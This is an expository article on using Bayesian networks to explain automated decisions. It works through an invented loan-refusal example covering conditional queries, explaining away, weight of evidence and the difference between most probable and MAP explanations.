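# Explaining automated decisions with Bayesian networks: conditional queries, most probable explanations and their limits

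## Bayesian networks and the decisions they are used to explain

A Bayesian network models how uncertain quantities depend on one another. It consists of a graph, in which each node stands for a variable and arrows join variables that depend on each other directly, and a table of probabilities for each node. The computer scientist Judea Pearl named these models in 1985. According to Pearl's *Bayesian Networks* (2011), they grew out of work in the late 1970s on reading comprehension, where a reader has to combine expectations about meaning with evidence from the words on the page. In the early 1980s they filled a gap in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, because the same network supports reasoning from causes to effects and from effects to causes. A doctor can use one to find the probability of a symptom given a disease, or of the disease given the symptom.

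The second direction is attractive when a computer has made a decision and somebody wants to know why. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan. A network of the applicant's situation can give the probability of each possible cause, or the most probable combination of causes given the file. Even if these results are correct, whether they explain the refusal depends on what the network models and which fact the question is about, and people can get both wrong.

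### The graph and its tables

The graph has to be directed and acyclic: every link is an arrow, and no route along the arrows leads back to where it started. The variables whose arrows point into a node are that node's parents. Each node carries a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of the variable's values for every combination of its parents' values. (A node without parents simply has a prior probability.) Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, define a Bayesian network as a pair, the graph and a probability distribution, where the distribution is the product of the local tables:

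P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

So to find the probability of one complete state of affairs, one looks up a single number in each table and multiplies them.

A hypothetical lender uses an automated system to accept or refuse loan applications. The example has five relevant variables, each "yes" or "no", and all its figures are invented.

| Variable | Meaning of "yes" | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
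|---|---|---|---|
| J | The applicant has a disrupted income | none | 0.10 |
| E | The credit file is mixed up with another person's | none | 0.05 |
| M | The file shows missed payments | J, E | 0.05 if neither J nor E; 0.60 if J only; 0.70 if E, whatever J is |
| O | Overdraft use is high | J | 0.70 if J; 0.20 if not |
| R | The system refuses the loan | M, O | 0.05 with neither M nor O; 0.20 with O only; 0.60 with M only; 0.95 with both |

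The arrows run from J to M, from E to M, from J to O, from M to R and from O to R.

J and E are latent variables, meaning that nobody records them. The lender sees only the file, not the lost job or clerical mix-up behind it. Such mix-ups happen in practice, and *Consumer Reporting Agencies*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of agencies that match data to the wrong people because they share common names. Probabilities for latent variables are also hard to obtain. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) names statistical data, the literature of the field and expert judgement as possible sources, but the lender could not get the 0.10 for J by counting its own files, because they don't record J.

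For the loan example the general formula becomes

P(j, e, m, o, r) = P(j) · P(e) · P(m | j, e) · P(o | j) · P(r | m, o)

Suppose an applicant's income has been disrupted, their file is their own, they have missed payments and high overdraft use, and the system refuses their application. The probability of this combination is 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.038, which is roughly 38 applicants in a thousand.

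Without a graph, one would need a full joint table. Five yes-or-no variables have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and because the probabilities must add up to one, 31 of them are free. The network needs only 12 numbers: one each for J and E, four for M (two of which are both 0.70), two for O and four for R. With twenty such variables, a full table has 1,048,575 free numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 160.

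### What the missing arrows assert

The saving has a price, and the chain rule of probability shows exactly what it is. Any distribution over the five variables, with or without a graph, satisfies

P(j, e, m, o, r) = P(j) · P(e | j) · P(m | j, e) · P(o | j, e, m) · P(r | j, e, m, o)

These factors hold 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 free numbers, 31 in all. The loan network shortens three of them. P(e | j) becomes P(e), on the assumption that a disrupted income has no bearing on whether a file gets mixed up. P(o | j, e, m) becomes P(o | j), on the assumption that once we know the state of someone's income, we learn nothing more about their overdraft from the mix-up or the missed payments. P(r | j, e, m, o) becomes P(r | m, o), so that the refusal depends on the file alone. Each missing arrow is an assumption of this sort. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) gives the product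 formula and the rule that every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents as two equivalent definitions of a Bayesian network.

Many further independences follow from these, and d-separation is the test for finding them on the graph. A set of variables d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them, where each step of a path may go with or against the arrow. Whether a known variable blocks a path depends on how the arrows meet at it, and *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) sets out the rules. In a chain, such as J → M → R, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. The same is true of a fork, such as M ← J → O. Missed payments and high overdraft use tend to occur together because a disrupted income produces both, but that particular link disappears among people whose income is known to be disrupted.

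A collider, where two arrows meet head to head, behaves in the opposite way. In J → M ← E, M blocks the path while its value is unknown, and learning it opens the path. Lost incomes and mixed-up files are unrelated among applicants as a whole, but they become related among applicants with missed payments on file, because finding someone else's records in a file leaves less reason to suspect a lost income. Learning a descendant of the collider has the same effect, so knowing that the system refused the loan is enough to make J and E dependent.

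Four paths connect the latent causes, J and E, to the refusal, R: J → M → R, J → O → R, E → M → R, and E → M ← J → O → R. Knowing both M and O blocks the first three. On the fourth, M is a collider, so knowing M opens the path there, but O is the middle of a chain further along, so knowing O blocks it. Refusal is therefore independent of both J and E given M and O.

Both facts are necessary. If only the missed payments are known, the long path stays open, and the probability of refusal is 0.77 when the file is the applicant's own but 0.69 when it is mixed up. The system receives no information about whether the file is mixed up. The probabilities differ because missed payments on the applicant's own file make a disrupted income more probable, and with it the high overdraft use that the system does take into account.

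Geiger and colleagues state the theorem that justifies this test. Every independence that d-separation finds holds in every distribution with the product form, and any independence it misses fails in at least one of them. A particular distribution can still have independences that come from its specific probabilities and can't be read from the arrows. In the loan example, the probability of missed payments on a mixed-up file is 0.70 whether or not the applicant's income is disrupted, so J and M are independent among mixed-up files even though an arrow joins them.

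The same work gives an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of arrows, and uses it to determine whether learning a variable's value could affect an answer and whether the numbers in a given table could. The probability of refusal given M and O depends only on R's own table. Changing the probability of disrupted income from 0.10 to 0.30 would leave the answer the same, so someone defending an explanation based on it doesn't need to argue over how common disrupted incomes are.

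An arrow in a Bayesian network does not by itself mean that one variable causes another. Renooij warns in *Surfing the waves of explanation* that graphs that appear to show different causal relations can represent the same probability distribution. The arrows in the loan example stand for causes because the example defines them that way.

### Three places for the decision

The formula is the same no matter who or what makes the decision, and the literature on explanation uses Bayesian networks in at least three arrangements.

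Sometimes the Bayesian network itself makes the decision. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) define a Bayesian network classifier as a network with a set of input features and one output variable, whose decision is the most probable output value given the features. They follow earlier work in placing the output at the top of the graph and the features at the bottom, so the arrows run from what is being judged to the recorded facts. Once its probability tables are fixed, such a classifier gives a definite output for every possible input, so they can translate it into a logical formula and extract a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the output whatever values the other features take.

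*A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) checks ten networks that rate creditworthiness, using a solver that searches for violations of a rule. One rule covers a person with no debt, a stable work history and an excellent payment record. With everything else held fixed, the rating should not be positive for poor or wealthy assets and negative for average ones. Three of the ten networks broke this rule. Because these networks make the decisions themselves rather than model another system that does, the violations are faults in the decisions.

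In the second arrangement, another system makes the decision, which is one node in a network that models the system's surroundings. In the loan example, this node is R, the output of the lender's software. The four figures in R's table describe how often the software refuses each type of file, and an analyst might have estimated them from past decisions. Pearl remarks that a Bayesian network models the environment rather than a reasoning process, and contrasts it with rule-based systems and neural networks. The loan network could therefore describe incomes, files and refusal rates very well without containing anything that resembles the software's calculation. If the lender changes its policy, R's table becomes wrong, while the rest of the network remains as accurate as before.

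The third arrangement explains an opaque system by fitting a second model, called a surrogate, to its behaviour. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) uses a linear surrogate. It generates variations on a single case, collects the opaque classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are taken as the importance of each feature. A Bayesian network can replace the linear model, and its tables then describe how the system responds to the cases the analyst chose.

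A reader who sees only the graph cannot tell these arrangements apart. The same drawing, with R at the bottom, could be an account of a lender's surroundings, a surrogate fitted to its software or, with a rule added for turning probabilities into refusals, the software itself. The first thing to establish about any explanation from a network is therefore where the decision came from, because the same probability may describe the decision procedure itself or be a statistical estimate about somebody else's procedure.

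### Explaining the record and explaining the decision

A refused applicant might want to know why the file shows missed payments, or why the system refused the loan. People often treat these as one question ("they turned me down because I lost my job"), but in the loan network J and E cause the missed payments, while the refusal depends directly on M and O.

Once M and O are both "yes", the probability of refusal is 0.95, whether or not the applicant's income was disrupted and whether or not the file is mixed up. The independence found above also holds in the other direction, so once the file is known, the refusal adds no information about the applicant's income. The system had no record of anybody's income being disrupted, and it would have treated an identical file with a different history in the same way. An analyst who finds that a disrupted income is by far the most probable background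 to a given file would therefore be wrong to conclude that this is why the system refused.

J is still relevant to refusals. Across all applicants, the probability of refusal is about 0.57 for those with a disrupted income and 0.13 for the rest, a difference that a regulator or a charity might care a good deal about. That difference arises entirely through what the disruption leaves on the file. For the applicant, an explanation of the record can be more useful than an explanation of the decision. "Missed payments" may be an accurate reason for the decision even when the payments belong to a stranger with the same name, and in that case the applicant needs to get the file corrected.

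US credit rules require explanations of the decision itself. Lenders that refuse credit must give specific reasons or tell applicants of their right to obtain them, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of this duty. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". In the loan example, the lender could cite M and O but not J and E, however probable J and E were. The lender must name the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, and the comment gives the age of a car as an example. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

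Even among recorded factors, how much a factor reveals about the risk can differ from how much it changed the score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) measures what a factor reveals as the change in the log odds of default when a lender who knows the rest of the record learns that factor. If the rest of the record implies a default probability of 10 percent and the applicant's revolving credit raises it to 20 percent, the odds grow by a factor of 2.25, so revolving credit supplies evidence of ln(2.25), or about 0.81. Two overlapping factors can each supply almost no evidence, because each repeats the other, even when the model takes a large amount off the score for one of them.

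They explain the refusal itself by comparing the applicant's score with the scores of people who passed, and the explanation depends on which people they choose. One applicant in their simulation had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to the gap when the comparison was with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed. When the same model compared the same applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27 percent of their credit on average, revolving credit contributed most. An explanation of a decision therefore needs a stated comparison as well as the right factors. Their conclusion that conditional evidence about default is not itself a reason for refusal seems right.

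The usual way of querying a Bayesian network creates a particular risk of explaining the record instead of the decision. Renooij divides a network's variables into three groups. The evidence consists of the variables whose values are known, together with those values. The target variables are those whose values an analyst seeks as the explanation. The intermediate variables are all the others, and the calculation sums over their possible values. If an analyst enters the missed payments (M), the overdraft use (O) and the refusal as evidence, only J and E remain as possible targets. The answer will then describe these latent causes and cannot include M and O, the variables the system responded to.

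Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff (2012), in *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*, object to this on general grounds. They distinguish the explanandum, the fact that needs explaining, from the other known facts. Someone who knows that it has been raining and wonders why the grass is wet does not want an explanation of the rain, because the rain is the explanation. In the loan example, the refusal is the explanandum, and the missed payments and overdraft use explain it as the rain explains the wet grass. Methods that try to explain all the evidence together cannot offer a known fact as the explanation.

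### Four kinds of explanation

Lacave and Díez classify the field's explanation methods by whether they explain the model, the reasoning or the evidence. These categories do not correspond to the distinction between record and decision.

Explanation of the model presents the graph and its tables, in words or pictures. Experts use it to find mistakes while they build a network, and novices can use it to learn about the domain. For the loan example, it would be the table given earlier. Explanation of the reasoning covers how the network produced a result, why it did not produce the one the user expected, and what different inputs would have produced. Explanation of the evidence involves finding values of the unobserved variables that would account for the observed ones, as a doctor looks for a disease that would account for symptoms. Lacave and Díez note that this assumes, usually implicitly,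 that the network is a causal model.

Which of these kinds of explanation applies to an automated decision depends on the network's role. When the network produces the decision, explaining its reasoning explains the decision, because no other reasoning was involved. When the decision is a node in a larger network, the same kind of explanation shows how the analyst's model produces a probability, but the lender's software may have worked differently. Explanation of the evidence, as Lacave and Díez describe it, accounts for the data in the record.

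Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, add a fourth kind, which they call explanation of decisions. Despite the name, its methods serve someone who has yet to decide rather than an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. They help determine whether there is enough information to act on and, if not, what more to collect. One such method calculates the probability that the decision would stay the same if the unknown facts were known. Derks and de Waal place their examples of loan refusals under other kinds of explanation. Whether a young buyer failed to qualify because of his age falls under reasoning, and which features of his risk profile contributed most to his refusal falls under evidence. The second example is awkward because the lender already has most features of a risk profile on file, while the usual methods for explaining evidence draw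 their answers from facts the lender doesn't have.

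## Conditional queries: how the evidence changes the probabilities

The simplest way to ask a network about facts the lender doesn't have is a conditional query, which requests the probability of some variables given the evidence. Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025), in *BayesL*, a formal language for questioning Bayesian networks, define the answer as a ratio:

P(a | b) = P(a and b) / P(b)

In the loan example, the conditional probability P(a | b) is the share of applicants with evidence b who also have a. Of all applicants, 10% have a disrupted income. The share rises to 44.9% among those whose file shows missed payments, and to 74.0% among those who also have high overdraft use.

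### Summing out the unknowns

One way to get these figures is to list all 32 combinations of the five variables and add up the probabilities of the ones that fit. With fifty yes-or-no variables, though, there would be about a quadrillion combinations. Variable elimination, which Zhang and Poole describe in *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference*, gets the same answer using smaller tables. It starts with the network's tables and fixes the evidence variables at their known values. It then removes the intermediate variables one at a time. For each one, it multiplies together all the tables that contain the variable and sums the product over the variable's values, which leaves a new table without it. When only the targets remain, it multiplies the remaining tables and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

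Suppose the evidence is missed payments and high overdraft use, and the target is J, the disrupted income. The variables to eliminate are R and E. R appears only in its own table, where the entries for this file are 0.95 for refusal and 0.05 for acceptance. They add up to one, so R drops out. E appears in its own table and in M's, and summing over it gives the probability of missed payments for each state of the applicant's income:

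- Disrupted: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.605
- Not disrupted: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.0825

It remains to multiply these by the prior probability of each state and by the matching entry for high overdraft use:

- Disrupted: 0.10 × 0.605 × 0.70 = 0.04235
- Not disrupted: 0.90 × 0.0825 × 0.20 = 0.01485

The total, 0.0572, is the probability of the evidence, and 0.04235 / 0.0572 is 0.740.

This calculation is exact. Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015), in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, explain that it reduces the computation by using the distributive rule, ab + ac = a(b + c), where the right-hand side needs one fewer multiplication.

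### The cost of an exact answer

The order of elimination doesn't affect the answer, but it can greatly affect the amount of computation. If we compute the prior probability of refusal, 0.173, by eliminating E, J, M and O in that order, no table covers more than three variables, or eight entries. If we eliminate M first, we have to multiply M's table, which contains J and E, by R's table, which contains O. The product covers all five variables and has 32 entries, so we have rebuilt the full joint table that the method was supposed to avoid.

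Peyrard and colleagues use a second graph to explain how much computation elimination takes. This graph ignores the directions of the arrows and adds a link between any two parents of the same child. Eliminating a variable then links all its remaining neighbours to one another. If each variable has at most K values and the one being eliminated has N neighbours, the step takes on the order of K^(N+1) operations. Treewidth is the largest N that occurs under the best elimination order, and for the loan network it is 2. The total number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of variables, but exponentially with treewidth. A network of a thousand yes-or-no variables with treewidth 2 needs thousands of operations, while one of only forty variables with treewidth 30 needs billions. Peyrard and colleagues therefore advise checking the treewidth before giving up on an exact answer. Finding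 the best order is itself hard, so programs use rules of thumb, such as eliminating whichever variable adds the fewest new links.

Special structure in the probability tables can make queries feasible when the structure of the graph doesn't. Zhang and Poole worked with two medical networks, of 364 and 421 variables, in which several causes contribute independently to the same effect. The standard method of the time ran out of memory before it could answer any query. Their version of variable elimination, which splits such tables into smaller pieces, answered almost all randomly generated queries that had twenty or fewer observations.

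Exact inference in general networks is PP-complete. *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) states this for the yes-or-no question of whether P(h | e) is greater than some threshold q. A question belongs to the class PP if a fast procedure that tosses coins can output "yes" more than half the time exactly when the true answer is yes. The margin above half may be very small. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) gives such a procedure, which draws a random case from the network and, when there is no evidence to condition on, outputs "yes" with probability ½ + ½(P(h) − q). If we ask whether the lender's refusal rate is above 0.17, it outputs "yes" about 50.15 percent of the time, and we would need several hundred thousand runs to tell that from a fair coin. In large networks the margin can be far smaller.

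"Complete" means that every other problem in PP can be turned into a query of this kind. A method that was fast on all networks would therefore solve every problem in PP quickly, and complexity theorists consider such a method highly unlikely. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) shows that the problem stays this hard even if the network uses only "and" or only "or" as a logical operation. But this result concerns the worst case and doesn't justify accepting an approximate answer from a network as small as the lender's.

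When exact inference takes too much computation, a common substitute is belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables repeatedly exchange summaries of what the evidence on their side implies. It is exact if the graph has no loops when the directions of the arrows are ignored. The loan network has a loop through J, M, R and O, so the same procedure is only approximate there, because evidence can travel round the loop and be counted more than once. *Cutset Sampling for Bayesian Networks* (2011) notes that belief propagation on graphs with loops often performs well, but that it may never converge and that its error has no guaranteed bound if it does.

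Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, compared loopy belief propagation with exact answers on four networks. On two artificial networks and on ALARM, a network for monitoring intensive-care patients, it settled within about 15 rounds on average and came close to the correct probabilities. On QMR-DT, which links some 600 diseases to 4,000 findings, it did not settle in any of the four test cases, and the probabilities of nearly all variables alternated between two values. Averaging the two values gave poor results. Damping the changes often made the procedure settle, but sometimes on badly wrong probabilities. The failures had much to do with how rare the diseases were, since all four cases settled once Murphy and colleagues replaced the prior probabilities, typically around one in a thousand, with random numbers between 0 and 1. This matters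 for explaining decisions because the causes of interest, such as a clerical mix-up or fraud, may well be rare too.

### Predictive, diagnostic and intercausal queries

Nicoletti and colleagues list three directions for conditional queries. One is predictive, from causes to effects. The probability of refusal is 0.173 for an applicant we know nothing about. It rises to 0.51 if the file is mixed up, or to 0.75 if the file shows missed payments.

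A diagnostic query goes from effects to causes. Missed payments raise the probability of a disrupted income from 0.10 to 0.449 and that of a mix-up from 0.05 to 0.260. If the only evidence is that the system refused the loan, these probabilities are 0.33 and 0.15. People easily confuse the probability of a cause given its effect with the probability of the effect given its cause. A mixed-up file has a 0.70 probability of showing missed payments, but a file with missed payments has only a 0.26 probability of being mixed up, because mix-ups are rare. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) cites a well-known study in which most of the doctors questioned about a breast cancer diagnosis gave probabilities about ten times too high.

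An intercausal query goes from one cause to another through an effect they share. High overdraft use has no direct connection with mix-ups, and on its own it leaves their probability at 0.05. But if the file also shows missed payments, high overdraft use lowers the probability of a mix-up from 0.260 to 0.153, because it makes a disrupted income more likely, and a disrupted income would account for the missed payments. This pattern is known as explaining away. If we learn for certain that the applicant's income was disrupted, the probability of a mix-up falls further, to 0.058, close to the original 0.05.

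It does not happen every time two causes share an effect. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, worked out the exact condition. For two otherwise unconnected causes A and B of an observed effect C, learning of A lowers the probability of B if and only if

P(c | a, b) · P(c | not a, not b) < P(c | a, not b) · P(c | not a, b)

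For missed payments, the left side is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 and the right side is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, so explaining away applies. If the inequality points the other way, finding one cause makes the other more likely. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of smoke, which may come from a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect a source of ignition.

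The loan network also contains a reversal. When the file shows no missed payments, learning that the applicant's income was disrupted raises the probability of a mix-up from 0.017 to 0.038, so an explanation that always presents causes as rivals would be wrong for this applicant. The probability rises because a clean file is strong evidence against a mix-up for someone with a steady income, whose own file would almost certainly be clean, but weak evidence against one for someone who has lost a job.

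Knowing about the refusal alone is also enough to connect the two causes, because the refusal is a descendant of the collider M. Once we know about it, learning of a disrupted income lowers the probability of a mix-up from 0.147 to 0.056. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (2013) extends the theory to this kind of indirect evidence.

### Dividing the credit among the findings

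An applicant or an auditor will often want to know which finding changed a probability the most. The two findings in the file together raise the probability of a disrupted income from 0.10 to 0.740, a rise of 0.640. If we enter the missed payments first, they account for 0.349 of that rise. If we enter them after the overdraft use, which by itself brings the probability to 0.280, they account for 0.460. Both figures are correct, and neither order is better justified than the other.

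Using odds removes the difficulty in this case. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the hypothesis that the applicant's income is disrupted, the ratio is 0.605 / 0.0825, or 7.33, for missed payments and 0.70 / 0.20, or 3.5, for high overdraft use. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by both ratios gives posterior odds of 2.85, or a probability of 0.740. The order of the findings makes no difference, because missed payments and overdraft use are independent once we know the state of the applicant's income.

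The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised:

woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

In natural logarithms, missed payments have a weight of 1.99 in favour of a disrupted income and high overdraft use a weight of 1.25, and we can simply add them. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend the measure partly because it keeps the evidence apart from the base rate. The general rule, however, has a condition in it:

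woe(h : e₁ and e₂) = woe(h : e₁) + woe(h : e₂ | e₁)

The second term is the weight of e₂ given e₁, which generally differs from the weight of e₂ alone. Sudjianto and Burakov compute conditional weights of this kind for credit factors. If the hypothesis is a mix-up instead of a disrupted income, the independence no longer holds and the order matters again, as the last two rows show.

| What we measure | Credit to missed payments | Credit to high overdraft use |
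|---|---|---|
| Rise in P(J), missed payments first | 0.349 | 0.291 |
| Rise in P(J), overdraft use first | 0.460 | 0.180 |
| Likelihood ratio for J, either order | 7.33 | 3.5 |
| Likelihood ratio for E, missed payments first | 6.67 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood ratio for E, overdraft use first | 3.43 | 1 |

A ratio of 1 means that a finding doesn't change the odds, and a ratio of 0.51 means that it roughly halves them. So whether high overdraft use counts against a mix-up depends on whether we already know about the missed payments.

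Separate weights mislead most when findings overlap. Suppose two credit bureaus report the same missed payments because one copied the other. Adding the separate weights multiplies the odds by 7.33 twice, but the lender learns nothing new from the copy, so its conditional weight is zero. A hypothesis can also remain improbable when the evidence for it has a large weight. For example, missed payments multiply the odds of a mix-up by 6.67, but a mix-up is still improbable.

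How much a weight tells us also depends on the hypothesis it supports. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, run an explanation method many times on the same case and measure how strongly the runs support a claim about which features matter. They prove that when the claim comes from the method's own average output, the weight grows without limit as the runs become more alike. This would happen even if the method were wrong in the same way every time. In that case, they treat the weight as a measure of stability and test the method against outside knowledge separately.

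Leave-one-out impact measures how much the answer changes when one finding is removed and all the others are kept. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, measure the change with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For a disrupted income, removing the missed payments gives an impact of 0.34 and removing the overdraft use gives 0.21. They also check whether each finding changes the probability in the same direction as the evidence as a whole. The whole file raises the probability of a mix-up from 0.05 to 0.153, but without the overdraft use it would be 0.260, so the overdraft use is conflicting evidence. A method that tried each finding alone would miss this, and Kyrimi and colleagues criticise an earlier system on those grounds.

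For 71 percent of responses in a trial with clinicians, the explanation included at least half of the factors the clinician had named. This is encouraging, but the measure was undemanding because listing extra factors did not lower the score.

When findings overlap, leave-one-out impact fails in the opposite way, much like the conditional weights of Sudjianto and Burakov. Each of the two identical bureau reports gets an impact of zero, even though the missed payments account for most of the change. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes this point about language models and contrasts leave-one-out impact with the Shapley value, which averages a finding's contribution over every order in which the findings could be entered and would give the two reports equal, non-zero credit. In the original example, the Shapley value would divide the full 0.64 rise in the probability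 of a disrupted income into about 0.40 for missed payments and about 0.24 for overdraft use. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) found that, in forecasting models with overlapping inputs, Shapley values were more reliable than one-at-a-time scores for ranking inputs by how much their loss would harm the forecast.

Averaging over the orders of entry gives a single figure of 0.40 for the missed payments, but it does not show that this is their true contribution, since no order produces that figure. When findings are independent given the hypothesis, as they are for a disrupted income, likelihood ratios seem better to report. Otherwise, an honest explanation of a finding's contribution has to include what else was already known.

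### What a probability can justify

A conditional query gives a degree of belief, which can be enough to act on. A probability of 0.153 that a file belongs partly to someone else is a good reason to check the applicant's name and date of birth before refusing the loan. This probability depends only on the network's accuracy about incomes and files, not on how the lender's software works.

Separate probabilities don't show which unknowns tend to occur together. Multiplying 0.740 by 0.153 would give about 11 percent of applicants with this file having both a disrupted income and a mixed-up file, but the joint probability in the network is 4 percent, because if one cause is present, the other is less needed to explain the evidence. Finding the best overall account of the file therefore requires querying the causes jointly.

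A conditional probability does not predict the effect of a change. The probability of refusal among applicants without missed payments is 0.08, but an applicant who wants their missed payments deleted should not expect the deletion to give them that probability. Most applicants without missed payments also have low overdraft use, and the deletion would not change this applicant's overdraft use.

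## Most probable explanations of all or some of the unknowns

Suppose an adviser at a charity is helping an applicant who knows only that the system refused the loan, and neither of them has seen the file. The adviser could query the loan network for the most probable account of everything they don't know, including what the file shows, or for only the two latent causes, without specifying what the file shows. The two answers contradict each other, although both seem to describe what probably happened.

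### The largest entry and the largest total

The most probable explanation (MPE) is the single most probable joint state of all the unobserved variables. If e is the evidence and u is a joint state of everything else, then

MPE = argmaxᵤ P(u, e)

where "argmax" means the state that gives the largest value. The MAP explanation (short for "maximum a posteriori") is the most probable joint state t of some chosen target variables, after summing over every joint state i of the intermediate variables:

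MAP = argmaxₜ Σᵢ P(t, i, e)

Neither formula divides by P(e), because dividing every candidate by the same number doesn't change which is largest. If there are no intermediate variables, the two explanations are the same. *Algorithms for Irrelevance-Based Partial MAPs* (Shimony, 2013) uses "MAP" for what Pearl called the MPE.

The adviser's only evidence is the refusal. The table gives the probability of every joint state of the other four variables, rounded to three decimal places.

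| Causes | Missed payments and high overdraft | Missed payments only | High overdraft only | Neither on file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.541 |
| Disrupted income only | 0.219 | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.312 |
| Mix-up only | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.128 |
| Both causes | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.018 |

The MPE is a disrupted income, no mix-up, missed payments and high overdraft use, which is the largest single entry at 0.219. The MAP explanation over J and E is the row with the largest total, which is "neither cause" at 0.541. A disrupted income alone totals 0.312. The "neither cause" row has a larger total because it has three fairly large entries, although none of them reaches 0.219.

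An adviser using the MPE would tell the applicant that a disrupted income caused the refusal. An adviser using the MAP explanation would say that the applicant's income was probably steady and the file probably their own. Both calculations are correct. The MPE is the best single guess about the whole situation, though it is wrong for 78 percent of refused applicants. The MAP explanation is a better guess about the causes alone, because it is right for 54 percent of refused applicants, while the causes in the MPE are right for only 31 percent. But the MAP explanation gives no cause, so it can hardly satisfy someone who wants to know why the system refused the loan.

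### Why the order of operations matters

With a small change, variable elimination can find the MPE. When it removes a variable, it keeps the largest product instead of summing the products, and records which value of the variable produced that product. This version is called max-product.

In the loan example, we can remove E first. For an applicant with a disrupted income and missed payments, "no mix-up" gives 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and "mix-up" gives 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, so we keep the larger number, 0.57. "No mix-up" also gives the larger number for the other three combinations of J and M. Removing J then leaves one number for each possible file, which we multiply by the probability that the system refuses that file.

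| File | Income disrupted | Income not disrupted | Larger value × probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and high overdraft | 0.0399 | 0.0086 | 0.0399 × 0.95 = 0.0379 |
| Missed payments only | 0.0171 | 0.0342 | 0.0342 × 0.60 = 0.0205 |
| High overdraft only | 0.0266 | 0.1625 | 0.1625 × 0.20 = 0.0325 |
| Neither | 0.0114 | 0.6498 | 0.6498 × 0.05 = 0.0325 |

The largest result is 0.0379, for the file with both. Tracing the recorded choices back from this result gives a disrupted income and no mix-up. Dividing 0.0379 by the probability of refusal, 0.173, gives the probability of this explanation given the refusal, 0.219.

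To find the MAP explanation, we sum over M and O and then maximise over J and E, and we can't swap the two steps. If we maximised first, we would pick the best pair of causes separately for each file and then add up the results, which is the same as adding the largest entry in each column of the earlier table. The total, about 0.71, is the probability of guessing the causes correctly after seeing the file, but the adviser hasn't seen it. It isn't the probability of any one state of the causes, because one of the four entries assumes a disrupted income and the other three assume neither cause.

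The intermediate variables therefore have to be eliminated first and the targets last. This adds no computation in the loan network, but it can make larger networks unmanageable. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) measured the effect on 100 random networks of 100 variables each, using the width of the elimination order, which for the best order is the treewidth. The widths ranged from 11 to 18 when the order was unrestricted, and from 22 to 34 when 25 target variables had to come last. A width of 30 already means billions of operations.

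The amount of computation also depends on where the targets are in the network. *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (2010) limits the exponential computation to targets that are "visible" to each other, meaning that some path between them contains no evidence and no other target.

### How hard the two problems are

Complexity theorists mostly study a yes-or-no version of each problem, which asks whether any joint state, together with the evidence, has a probability above some threshold q. For the MPE, this question is NP-complete. NP is the class of questions for which we can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes". Here the proof is a joint state, and we check it by multiplying one number from each table. Finding such a state is difficult because n yes-or-no unknowns have 2ⁿ joint states.

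*Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) shows why the search is hard by turning logical formulas into networks. Each variable in the formula becomes a fair coin toss, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose table contains only zeros and ones. The evidence is that the whole formula is true. For the formula "neither x₁ nor x₂, and not x₃", only the state in which all three variables are false has a probability above zero, which is 1/8. A fast method for finding the MPE could therefore be used to decide whether any formula can be true, a problem to which every other problem in NP reduces.

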